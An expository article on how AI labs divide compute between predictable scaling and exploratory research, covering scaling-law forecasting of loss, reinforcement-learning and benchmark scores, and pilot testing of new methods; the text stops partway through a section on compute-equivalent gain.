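# Choosing AI research directions: forecasting the returns to scaling and to exploratory research

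## The choice between scaling and exploring

Organisations that build or fund artificial intelligence have to divide limited computing time, staff and money among research directions. This is hard largely because some results are far easier to forecast than others. Suppose a research lead at a mid-sized laboratory has one million GPU-hours for the coming quarter, worth about $2 million at $2 an hour. (A GPU is the kind of chip that does most AI calculation, and a GPU-hour is one such chip running for an hour.) She can use all of them on a larger run of her laboratory's current method, or she can give 100,000 hours each to ten untried ideas. Her team has run the current method at several smaller sizes and can estimate fairly closely how good the larger model will be. They know very little about the ten ideas, except that most will probably come to nothing and that one might make every later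 run cheaper.

The larger run is a case of predictable scaling, which means putting more compute, data or parameters into a known method whose gains follow a fitted curve. Funding any of the ten ideas is an exploratory bet, meaning that the idea will probably fail and nobody can yet predict its payoff from a fitted curve. Both definitions depend on the evidence, not on the size or ambition of the work, so a hundred-million-dollar run can be predictable scaling and one person's week of tinkering can be an exploratory bet.

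### What a training run involves

A language model is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a program feeds the model text, compares its prediction for each next token (a word or piece of a word) with the actual one, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, describes this process as training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, on a very large body of data.

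A language model's loss is its average prediction error on text held back from training, and lower is better. The error on a single token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in four has a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39. Researchers also report perplexity, the exponential of the loss. This model's perplexity is 4, the same uncertainty as a choice among four equally likely tokens.

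Compute is the amount of calculation a run uses. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP, roughly single additions or multiplications), in GPU-hours or in dollars. Training compute for notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, according to Our World in Data, and the highest estimate, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. To move between the units, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this formula:

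cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a run achieves. Nvidia's H800, the chip in their calculations, peaks at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. At 25% utilisation, the research lead's million GPU-hours come to about 8.9 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the estimate for Astra.

Hyperparameters are settings that people choose before a run starts, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the parameters. A new method with badly chosen hyperparameters can lose to an old one that has been tuned for years, and the team may then drop an idea that works.

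Training on text is only the first stage, called pretraining. In the second, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a checker scores the attempts, and the program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this second stage teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code, and that pretraining loss does not depend on this stage. Kaplan still calls loss an excellent research tool, because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

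Customers, though, pay for performance on downstream tasks such as coding, and loss can be a poor guide to that performance. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, lists losses beside scores on a general capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower score (137 against 149). A research lead who can forecast loss very well may therefore still forecast a model's abilities poorly.

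### How a bet becomes a forecast

Predictable scaling and exploratory bets are the ends of a range, and a research direction can move along it. Suppose one of the ten ideas is a new rule for adjusting parameters. At first the team has only an argument for it. They run a pilot, a small experiment to decide whether a large one is worthwhile, and the new rule beats the old one. They then repeat the comparison at three or four sizes, each several times larger than the last, and fit a scaling law, a formula that relates loss to compute. The lead can now compare the new rule with the larger run in the same units. Reinforcement learning for language models has moved along the range in much the same way, and researchers now fit curves to it too.

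A fitted curve covers one method and is not a reliable guide once the method changes. Trends over calendar time are even less reliable, because they combine the effects of bigger runs and better methods. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined the losses that OpenAI published for 13 models, measured on the same held-out data from the company's codebase. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. The earlier points showed no sign of the break, whatever caused it. A planner who treated the old trend as a scaling law and extended it nine months from February would have expected a fall of about 0.017, roughly a seventh of the 0.117 that the new slope gives.

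### Why organisations drift towards exploitation

In the management paper *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, March (1991) distinguished exploration (search, experimentation, risk taking, discovery) from exploitation (refinement, production, efficiency, execution). Predictable scaling is a fairly pure case of exploitation. March thought an organisation could do too much of either. One that only explores spends its resources on experiments and ends up with "too many undeveloped new ideas and too little distinctive competence", while one that only exploits settles into a method that is decent but worse than others it could have found.

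He expected organisations to drift towards exploitation because of how feedback arrives. Compared with the returns from exploitation, those from exploration are less certain, come later, and are harder to trace to their cause, and they often go to a different part of the organisation from the one that did the work. An organisation that learns from its own experience will therefore keep learning that exploitation works. The effect compounds, because practising a method makes the organisation better at it, which raises the reward for using it again. Untried alternatives then look worse by comparison, even where equal practice would have made them better.

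Sensible decisions can lead a lab to favour scaling over exploration. If the research lead picks the larger run three quarters in a row, she will probably have three results close to forecast and a team that is very good at large runs. If she funds thirty ideas over the same period, she might have twenty-eight failures to explain and two successes that improve somebody else's model the following year. In *Turning compute into intelligence*, from the investor publication Air Street Press, an Anthropic researcher describes a mild version of this pressure. A doctoral student can follow a question because it is interesting, whereas researchers at a frontier laboratory weigh cost and benefit and ask whether the answer will help make Claude smarter. Experiments that pass go up to the people who decide on the big runs, who want to reduce uncertainty before committing compute. This filter is sensible,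 and it favours ideas whose usefulness somebody can already argue for.

March argued for his account of the drift without measurements of real firms. His simulation tests a related question, how fast conformity affects what an organisation learns. Fifty members and a shared code each hold beliefs about 30 two-valued features of the world. Members adopt the code's beliefs at one rate, and the code adopts those of better-informed members at another. Across 80 repetitions, organisations ended up knowing the most when the code learned quickly and the members conformed slowly. When members conformed quickly, everyone agreed early, and the code had no better-informed dissenters left to learn from. The model suggests that a laboratory may benefit from some researchers who are slow to adopt the house view. But it is a toy model, and it can't be used to work out how many such researchers to employ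 or how much compute to give them. *Revisiting James March (1991)*, a review of the research that followed, still called for more work on what leads organisations to explore or exploit.

### Where the money goes

Most of laboratories' research compute does not go into the large runs that produce their released models, although one might expect it to if laboratories do drift towards exploitation. Denain and Wu, writing for the research group Epoch AI, estimated how much of three companies' spending on research and development (R&D) compute went to these final training runs.

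| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | H2 2024 to H1 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The numerator and denominator of each share are both estimates. The OpenAI total comes from documents that the company showed to investors in September 2024, so it includes projections for the last quarter of that year. Epoch AI started from press reports of $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute. The $1 billion was one year's portion of a cost that OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which implies $2 billion of research compute in 2024 and $5 billion in all. If it had assumed three years, the total would be $6 billion and the share about 8%.

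Epoch AI had to estimate the cost of the final runs from outside evidence. It assumed that GPT-4.5's run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The low ends multiply to $130 million and the high ends to $1.2 billion. Neither extreme is likely, since all three inputs would have to err in the same direction, but the range shows how uncertain the estimate is. For OpenAI's other models, Epoch AI estimated FLOP and converted them to dollars. Its estimate for the video model Sora Turbo ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP, a factor of a hundred.

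MiniMax and Z.ai are smaller Chinese companies that listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to publish their accounts, so their spending totals are more reliable. Denain and Wu matched each company's spending to the models it released a quarter later, reasoning that firms pay for a model some months before its release. They then converted training FLOP into dollars with the formula above, drawing utilisation and price at random 50,000 times to see how much the estimate varied. It varies widely, since a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $12 million at 35% utilisation and $1.50 an hour, and about $56 million at 15% and $3. Reinforcement learning is even harder to price. Denain and Wu's main text gives its utilisation as 5% to 20%, but their appendix gives 1% to 10%, a difference that could roughly triple the estimated cost of that stage.

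They say the error bars on all three shares are wide. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which they estimate cost between $5 million and $51 million to train, or 4% to 36% of the company's R&D compute budget. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. That lowers the share too much, because it removes Hailuo's final runs but leaves Hailuo's research in the total. The ranking of the three companies is therefore not very reliable. The broader finding that final runs made up a minority of spending at each company seems much more reliable.

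These are also shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of computation, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently, with time lost to failed jobs, debugging and waiting. If final runs took 10% of spending at 30% utilisation and everything else ran at 15%, final runs would account for about 18% of the computation.

The estimates don't show how much of the other 77% to 90% goes to open-ended exploration. It could be most of it or very little of it. The remainder mixes scaling experiments, synthetic data (training text that models generate), unreleased models, and basic research. Many scaling experiments exist to make the next large run less risky, which puts them at the predictable end of the range. OpenAI's reported split between training and research compute doesn't help, because the company has not explained how it separates the two. Newer disclosures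 divide the budget differently. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that, by the company's figures for one week, about 6% of R&D compute went to safety work and about 12% to research that AI itself drives. Either category could contain both predictable and exploratory work.

Budgets have grown greatly since the period Denain and Wu studied. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A rough check suggests that final runs are still a small part of this spending. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December that most of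 the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, as 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). On Denain and Wu's formula, at $2 an hour, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $225 million at 25% utilisation and $560 million at 10%, a few per cent of Anthropic's spending in that quarter. That spending includes the cost of serving customers, though, and Anthropic's largest models may have taken more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

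### Who decides, and what they want

The right split also depends on who is choosing. The leading laboratories compete with one another, so they want to have better models than their rivals soon, and enough revenue to pay for the next round of compute. Their legal duties can be broader. Anthropic, for example, is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its shareholders' interests against its mission of developing AI responsibly (Axios, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026). But competition still weighs heavily. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the core business plan in the company's stock-market prospectus as using AI to build better AI, with a warning that the business will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so.

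A new company usually can't outspend OpenAI on scaling the same method, so its founders have a reason to offer investors a different one. Those investors hold stakes in many companies and can accept most of them failing if the occasional success is very large. Public funders, such as national science agencies, want knowledge that spreads beyond the people they fund, and often also want to train researchers and strengthen domestic industry. Philanthropic funders pursue a chosen cause, such as AI safety, and tend to look for work that would not happen without their money.

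Funders with different aims can make opposite decisions even when they agree on the odds. March noted that the returns from exploration and exploitation differ in how they spread within and beyond the organisation. Suppose one of the research lead's ten ideas costs $200,000 to test and has a 2% chance of working. If it works, it will save her laboratory $5 million and the whole field, including her laboratory, $50 million. The test is worth $100,000 to the laboratory, half of what it costs. It is worth $1 million to a public agency that counts everyone's savings.

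## Forecasting what more compute will buy

Before the research lead can weigh her larger run against ten untried ideas, she needs to estimate what the larger run will give her. She can do this with a small fraction of the run's compute by extending a curve fitted to smaller models. *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the information page for one of the Marin project's models, reports that the project's preregistered forecast came within 0.2% of the final loss of a 25-billion-parameter model, using 1/300 of the run's compute. At that ratio, the lead's forecast would use about 3,300 of her million GPU-hours.

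Forecasts like this work best for pretraining loss. Researchers have tested them less for reinforcement learning, and they often fail for downstream tasks.

### Fitting a curve to small models

The usual procedure has five steps.

1. Train a ladder of small models on the same data and with the same method as the planned run, spacing them by equal multiples of compute (10¹⁸, 10¹⁹, 10²⁰ and 10²¹ FLOP, for example).
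2. Tune the learning rate, batch size and other hyperparameters at every size, or tune only very small models and carry the settings upward by a rule.
3. Fit a curve to all the models except the largest one or two.
4. Check the curve against those largest models, and look for the cause if it misses.
5. Refit with every model included, extend the curve to the planned run, and attach an error range.

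The formula that later work most often uses, or compares itself with, comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

loss = E + a/N^α + b/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which Hoffmann and colleagues take to be the inherent unpredictability of text. The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the third is the loss added by training on finite data. Hoffmann and colleagues used a computer search to find the five constants (E, a, b, α and β) that bring the formula closest to the losses of the small models. They started the search from many different guesses and used an error measure that gives outlying runs little weight.

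Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so compute C is about 6ND. At a fixed budget, a larger model must therefore see fewer tokens. Choosing the model size that minimises loss at each budget turns the formula into a power law in compute, as Pearce and Song (2024) set out in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*:

loss = E + k/C^γ, where γ = αβ/(α + β)

The best model size for a compute budget C grows as C^(β/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, model size and the amount of training data should both grow with the square root of compute.

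### A worked forecast

Suppose the lead's ladder gives an irreducible loss of 1.7, a reducible loss (the part above that floor) of 1.0 at 10²¹ FLOP, and an exponent of 0.05. Her forecast is then

loss = 1.7 + 1.0 × (C/10²¹)^−0.05

Ten times more compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.891, so each tenfold increase removes about 11% of what remains.

| Compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss | Total loss | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
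|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 1.000 | 2.700 | |
| 10²² | 0.891 | 2.591 | 0.109 |
| 10²³ | 0.794 | 2.494 | 0.097 |
| 10²⁴ | 0.708 | 2.408 | 0.086 |

Her planned run, at about 8.9 × 10²³ FLOP, is close enough to the last row that its forecast loss is also about 2.41. With half the hours, it would be about 2.44. The second half-million hours would therefore lower the loss by about 0.025, and she should weigh that reduction against five of the ten ideas, which would take the same number of hours.

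An exponent of 0.05 is low for a formula with a floor. It implies that halving the reducible loss, the part above the floor, takes about a million times more compute. With the exponent of 0.178 that Pearce and Song give for Hoffmann's models, it takes about fifty times more.

The forecast also needs a range. If the true exponent is between 0.04 and 0.06, the loss will be between 2.57 and 2.61 at 10²² FLOP, and between 2.36 and 2.46 at 10²⁴. The range at 10²⁴ is wider than the gain from the last tenfold increase in compute. As *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains, the effect of an error in the exponent grows with the logarithm of the distance from the small runs, and uncertainty about the floor widens the range further.

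Errors in some small runs distort the forecast much more than errors in others. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) works through the case in which the team already knows the loss floor, so fitting the curve means fitting a straight line on logarithmic axes. On those axes, the forecast is a weighted sum of the measured points. For runs at 10¹⁸, 10¹⁹, 10²⁰ and 10²¹ FLOP and a target of 10²⁴, the weights are −1.1, −0.2, 0.7 and 1.6. If poor tuning makes the smallest model's reducible loss 1% too high, the line becomes too steep and the forecast is 1.1% too low. The same error in the largest model makes the forecast 1.6% too high. A team with spare compute should probably repeat its smallest and largest runs before adding more in between.

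Leaving out the floor also makes a forecast too optimistic. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, a web tool for exploring fits to Marin's models, warns that a fit without one predicts too low a loss at very large compute. In the worked example, a pure power law through the curve's values at 10¹⁸ and 10²¹ FLOP (3.11 and 2.70) gives 2.34 at 10²⁴ instead of 2.41. The lead would overestimate the improvement by most of what another tenfold increase in compute would bring.

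### How accurate loss forecasts are

*Predict before you train* (2026) supports Marin's result with a similar test on models of particle-physics data. The forecast was fitted to runs of up to 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Five further models, trained with up to 113 times that compute, all came within 0.66% of the forecast, with an average error of 0.26%.

The choice of formula also affects accuracy. *Skaling* (2026) fitted several formulas to lower-compute runs in the Farseer collection and used them to forecast 112 higher-compute runs. Its own formula had an average error of 0.60%, about a quarter of that of Hoffmann's formula. Hoffmann's error was highest, at 3.47%, for models with close to the best balance of parameters and data. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026), which also used Farseer, found that Hoffmann's formula predicted too high a loss for the runs that used the most compute. A lead who relies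 on it may therefore be slightly too pessimistic about scaling.

Some of this error is predictable. *Meta Models* (2026) started with a Hoffmann-style fit to 81 of Marin's smaller runs, then used a neural network to predict the fit's errors from each run's settings. On seven larger runs, the plain fit was off by 0.149 on average, the Marin team's own forecast by 0.018, and the corrected fit by 0.009. But the corrected fit's error rose from 0.005 at 10²¹ FLOP to 0.032 at 10²³. The corrected fit also came after the large runs had finished, unlike Marin's forecast.

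Percentages make all these errors look smaller than they are, because much of the loss is a floor that no amount of compute will remove. In the worked example, 1% of the total loss is 0.024, about as much as the lead gains by doubling her compute. A forecast with an error of 0.2% is good enough to help her decide whether to double, and one with an error of 1% may not be. (If the error is the same at both sizes, it cancels when she compares them, but it won't cancel when she compares two different methods.)

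*ArchSpace* (2026) describes a team whose scaling law predicted too high a loss for every run of one model, by about 1% on average. The model was trained on about 130 tokens per parameter, whereas the longest ladder run of that size used about 10. The recipes the team was choosing among all finished within 1% of the lowest loss, so the forecast error was about as large as the differences between them. The recipe with the lowest loss also did not have the best benchmark score.

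### How the first scaling laws went wrong

The best-known failed scaling forecast came from a curve that fitted its data very well. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that loss falls as a power law in model size, data and compute. It concluded that the best use of a given amount of compute was to train a very large model on relatively little data and stop well before the model had finished improving. It estimated that a laboratory with ten times the compute should make its model 5.5 times as large and use 1.8 times as much data.

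Developers largely followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and Gopher had 280 billion, and each trained on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues then trained over 400 models and estimated the best size for a given amount of compute in three ways. In one, they trained models of many sizes at each of nine compute budgets and took the size with the lowest loss. All three methods implied that parameters and data should grow about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each for ten times more compute. To test this, the team used the same amount of compute as Gopher to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks, and by more than seven percentage points on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions.

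Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the gap between their results and those of Kaplan and colleagues to the learning-rate schedule. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for every model, so short runs never reached the low rates that would have improved their final loss. Two later studies found that the schedule explains little of the gap.

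Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, rebuilt Kaplan's set-up and corrected it one step at a time. The table shows the exponent they found at each stage for how the best model size grows with compute, on two sets of training text. Hoffmann's exponent is about 0.50.

| Set-up | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan's | 0.864 | 0.835 |
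| Also counts the final layer's compute | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Also shortens the warmup for small models | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Also matches learning-rate decay to run length | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Tunes batch size and optimiser settings for each size, with no decay | 0.518 | 0.497 |

Each of the main causes distorted the results for small models more than for large ones. Leaving out the final layer understated compute by roughly 10% for the larger models and 90% for the smallest. The warmup, when the learning rate gradually rises at the start of training, lasted for 1.57 billion tokens for every model. Many small models should have finished training by then, so they appeared to need more data than they did. The fixed batch size left small models with only a few hundred updates.

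Pearce and Song attribute most of the gap to how parameters were counted. Kaplan and colleagues left out the parameters in the embedding layers, which convert tokens to numbers and make up a large share of a small model. When Pearce and Song applied Kaplan's counting rule and model sizes to Hoffmann's formula, they got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78, close to the 0.73 that Kaplan and colleagues published. They also trained five tiny models and found an exponent of 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without the embeddings. Porian and colleagues attribute less of the gap to counting, because about half of it remained after they corrected the count. Neither study found that learning-rate decay mattered much.

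The faulty fits looked good, which is worrying for a decision-maker. In Porian and colleagues' reproduction of Kaplan's set-up, the fitted line explained over 99% of the variation in the best model size. If compute grows a thousandfold, an exponent of 0.73 makes the best model 155 times larger, while an exponent of 0.50 makes it 32 times larger. A planner who trusted the 0.73 exponent would therefore build a model about five times too big.

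Hoffmann's own constants have needed correction as well. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, partly reconstructed the data and disputed the published confidence intervals. Pearce and Song list both the original and the re-estimated constants. At 10²¹ FLOP, the two versions of the formula predict losses within 0.01 of each other. At 10²⁴ FLOP, they predict losses of 1.90 and 1.96, and the best model sizes they predict are about 52 billion and 96 billion parameters.

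### Forecasting reinforcement learning

A reinforcement-learning run needs a different curve because its score, the share of problems the model solves, cannot exceed 100% and usually levels off well before that. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent over 400,000 GPU-hours on experiments, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter model solving maths problems. They tracked the model's pass rate on 1,000 problems kept out of training and fitted

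pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, B is how steeply the pass rate rises, and C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half of its eventual gain.

In their largest test, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and predicted the rest, up to 100,000. The prediction closely matched the result, but the test was easier than it sounds. With the constants they report (A = 0.645, B = 1.70 and C_mid = 10,909 hours), the run had made 93% of its eventual gain by 50,000 hours and 98% by 100,000, so the second 50,000 hours can't have added more than about 0.03 to the pass rate. They also extrapolated by a factor of only two, compared with 300 for Marin's loss forecast.

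The forecast did correctly predict that the run would flatten, which a pretraining-style power law would have missed. When Khatri and colleagues fitted the power law to the same run between 1,500 and 50,000 hours, it gave a ceiling of 1.0, meaning the model would eventually solve everything. When they dropped the data before 5,000 hours, the power law's ceiling fell to 0.74, while the saturating curve gave 0.645 both times.

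Khatri and colleagues also found that some methods led early but leveled off at lower ceilings. Letting the model write answers of up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but raised the ceiling from 0.610 to 0.645. According to the fitted curves, after 5,000 GPU-hours the short-answer version had made 79% of its eventual gain and the long-answer version 18%. A team comparing scores at that point would have dropped the version with the higher ceiling. Fitting curves helps only if the runs are long enough, because it is hard to predict where a run will level off while it is still far below its midpoint.

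One of the largest improvements was a numerical fix. During reinforcement learning, one program generates the model's answers and another updates its parameters, and small rounding differences between them can disrupt training. Using higher-precision numbers in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The benefit depended on the rest of the method. When Khatri and colleagues removed the fix from their final recipe, the 8-billion-parameter model's ceiling hardly changed, although a larger model did worse. Most of the other changes they tested affected how fast a run approached its ceiling but hardly moved the ceiling itself. They treat differences in the ceiling below 0.02 as noise, because three repeats of the same recipe varied by up to 0.015.

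These curves describe one model and one set of training problems. With the same recipe, a larger model, Llama-4 Scout, had a ceiling of 0.71 and outperformed the smaller model with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

Later work asks how to divide the compute within a run. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, measured it as the total number of attempts the model makes:

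total attempts = problems per batch × attempts per problem × update steps

Over about 120,000 GPU-hours of experiments, they found that the best number of attempts per problem rises with the compute budget and then levels off. On easy problems it levelled off at 512, though they tried up to 2,048. It levelled off lower on hard problems, where many of the extra attempts went to problems the model never solved and so learned nothing from. The number of problems per batch made little difference within a moderate range. They recommend setting attempts per problem according to the budget, using the smallest batch of problems that trains stably, and using the remaining compute for more update steps. Khatri and colleagues had found that attempts per problem hardly mattered when they held the total batch fixed, but they tried only 8 to 32.

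A planner must also divide compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) combines Hoffmann's formula with a reinforcement-learning curve and searches 400 ways of splitting each budget. The best share for reinforcement learning rises with total compute, while at small budgets most of the final performance comes from pretraining. These results are predictions from the combined formula, for budgets up to 10²¹ FLOP. That is roughly a thousandth of the lead's budget, so she should take the upward trend seriously but ignore the exact shares.

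### From loss to useful ability

Even if the lead's loss forecast is right, she still has to work out what a loss of 2.41 means for the tasks she cares about. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. After a standard transformation of the loss, a straight line closely fit performance on 18 of them, or 39%.

Scores on the other 28 tasks did not improve predictably with scale. On some, they stayed near the level of guessing until the models reached a certain size, then rose abruptly. On others, larger models did worse (inverse scaling). Scores can also fall and then recover in a U shape, so a forecaster who had seen only small models would predict continued decline. Some tasks were too noisy to show a shape, and some showed no trend.

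A model's score can rise abruptly even when its underlying abilities improve steadily. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model must get all of them right. At 50% accuracy per step it solves about 0.1% of such problems, at 80% about 11%, and at 95% about 60%. Measuring accuracy per step would reveal the steady improvement. Lourie and colleagues note that changing the metric sometimes removes the jump, but not always.

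The 39% is specific to the models and tasks examined. Two studies trained models on the same text, but their trends differed on all three tasks compared. On a test of common-sense questions, scores rose smoothly as loss fell in one study but went up and down in the other. On a set of yes/no questions, one study found no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

Lourie and colleagues cite several studies in which models with the same pretraining loss had about the same task scores, even when they differed in size and in how long they had trained. The lead can therefore use loss as a fair summary of progress, but only while her pretraining data stays fixed. In one of Lourie and colleagues' examples, models trained on C4, a collection of web text, did much better on a sentence-completion task than those trained on RedPajama, another collection, even at a worse loss on computer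 code. For a question-answering task, changing the text used to measure loss reversed which collection looked better. Reinforcement learning also breaks the link between pretraining loss and task scores, as it did for GPT-4o and o1.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, are more optimistic. They skip loss and fit task scores directly to compute, as OpenAI had done for GPT-4's coding score. Their formula is

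−ln(score) = k/C^α

with scores on multiple-choice tests rescaled so that guessing counts as zero. On 12 benchmarks, the average error was about 2 percentage points for models with up to 6.7 times more compute than any in the fit. The error was 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Krajewski and colleagues argue that going through loss is less accurate because the error in forecasting loss adds to the error in converting it to a score.

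Krajewski and colleagues' result is compatible with that of Lourie and colleagues. Krajewski's team kept the data mixture and the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed, extrapolated a short way, and left out models that scored within five points of guessing. Under those conditions the lead can probably forecast a benchmark score quite well, but she would struggle to do so if all her small models scored near zero.

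### Better ways to predict task scores

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, deal with that case by making the test easier. They show each model part of a worked solution and vary how much it sees, from nothing to everything. Even small models score above zero with enough help, and their scores rise smoothly as the help increases. The researchers then fit one curve to compute and help together, and read off the forecast for a large model with no help.

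A forecast using hints and Marin models of up to 10²⁰ FLOP came within 3 points of the 10²³ FLOP model's actual GSM8K score of 25.9%. An ordinary fit was 13 points too low, and still 12 points too low when it included models of up to 10²² FLOP. This version of the method used a stronger model to steer the answers, while simpler versions put part of the solution in the prompt. Across several model families and benchmarks, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3. The main comparison leaves out families in which every model already scored above zero, so the 21-point error is for cases that are unusually hard for ordinary fits.

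Much of the accuracy came from repeating runs. The average error on the Marin models was 3.3 points with up to three training runs at each compute level, each from a different random start, compared with 10.2 points with only one run per level. The method also requires a correct worked solution for every problem, which will be harder to supply as benchmarks become more difficult.

In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) train a small neural network on the training histories of public models instead of using a fixed formula. The network takes the accuracies from the first 20% of a run, and the probabilities that the model being trained gives to individual tokens, and predicts the accuracies for the rest of the run. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 points, against 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve, even though the researchers gave the curve the true future losses.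 The network also produces error ranges, and its 80% ranges contained the actual result 77.6% of the time, close to the intended rate.

In predicting which of two training configurations would finish ahead, the network was right 76.6% of the time, compared with about 64% for the standard curve and 50% for random guessing. The network needs data from the first fifth of a run, so the lead can't use it to decide whether to start her million-hour run, but it could help her decide whether to continue after 200,000 hours.

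### Judging a scaling forecast

A decision-maker who receives a forecast from her own team or from a company seeking funds can check most of it without refitting anything.

1. Find out exactly what the curve predicts. It may be loss, pass rate on problems like those in training, or score on a separate benchmark, and the value of the run may depend on something else again.
2. Divide the planned compute by that of the largest model in the fit. Published tests have succeeded at ratios of 100 to 300 for loss, but Krajewski and colleagues went only to 6.7 for task scores, and Khatri and colleagues to about 2 or 3 for reinforcement learning.
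3. Ask which runs the team held out. *Practical Scaling Laws* points out that randomly chosen ones have fitted runs on either side of them, so they test the curve only where it is easy to get right. The held-out runs should be the largest.
4. Ask whether anyone recorded the forecast before the large run began. A team that already has the answer can try formulas until one fits.
5. Look at a plot of the curve's errors against compute. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, advises treating any pattern in them as a sign that the formula has missed something, such as a change in the data or a badly tuned optimiser.
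6. Check that the team tuned every size separately, counted all the parameters, and repeated the smallest and largest runs.
7. Compare the planned run's data, optimiser and tokens per parameter with the ladder's. If any of them differs, the curve may belong to a different method.
8. For a task score, ask how many of the small models scored clearly above guessing. If none did, an ordinary fit is close to worthless.
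9. Have the team drop the smallest model, refit, and then try a second formula. The spread of answers is a rough lower limit on the uncertainty.
10. Convert the error range into compute. In the worked example, an error of 0.025 in loss is worth a doubling of the budget. If the range is wider than the gap between the options, the forecast can't settle the choice.

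## Testing a new method at small scale

A scaling forecast covers only one method, so the research lead can't use hers to judge the ten untried ideas. Giving each idea 100,000 GPU-hours would use up her whole budget. Pilots use much less compute, and a sound one has six steps.

1. Take the strongest version of the current method as the baseline, and tune it as thoroughly as the new method.
2. Train both methods on the same data at three or more well-separated sizes.
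3. Compare losses only at the end of each run.
4. Convert the difference at each size into a compute-equivalent gain, and see whether the gain grows or shrinks with size.
5. Leave the largest size out of the fit and use it to check the prediction.
6. If the new method looks worthwhile at the scale of the planned run, pay for a test ten to a hundred times larger than the pilot before paying for the full run.

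### Compute-equivalent gain

The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a new method cuts the compute needed to match the old method's result. At a given loss L,

compute-equivalent gain = C_old(L) / C_new(L)

where C_old(L) and C_new(L) are the amounts of compute with which the two methods reach that loss. A gain above 1 favours the new method. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, credit the measure to Davidson and colleagues, who introduced it in 2023 for improvements made after training.

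A pilot usually gives two losses at the same compute, so the lead needs the old method's curve to convert them. If the old method's reducible loss follows a power law with exponent γ, then

gain = (R_old / R_new)^(1/γ)

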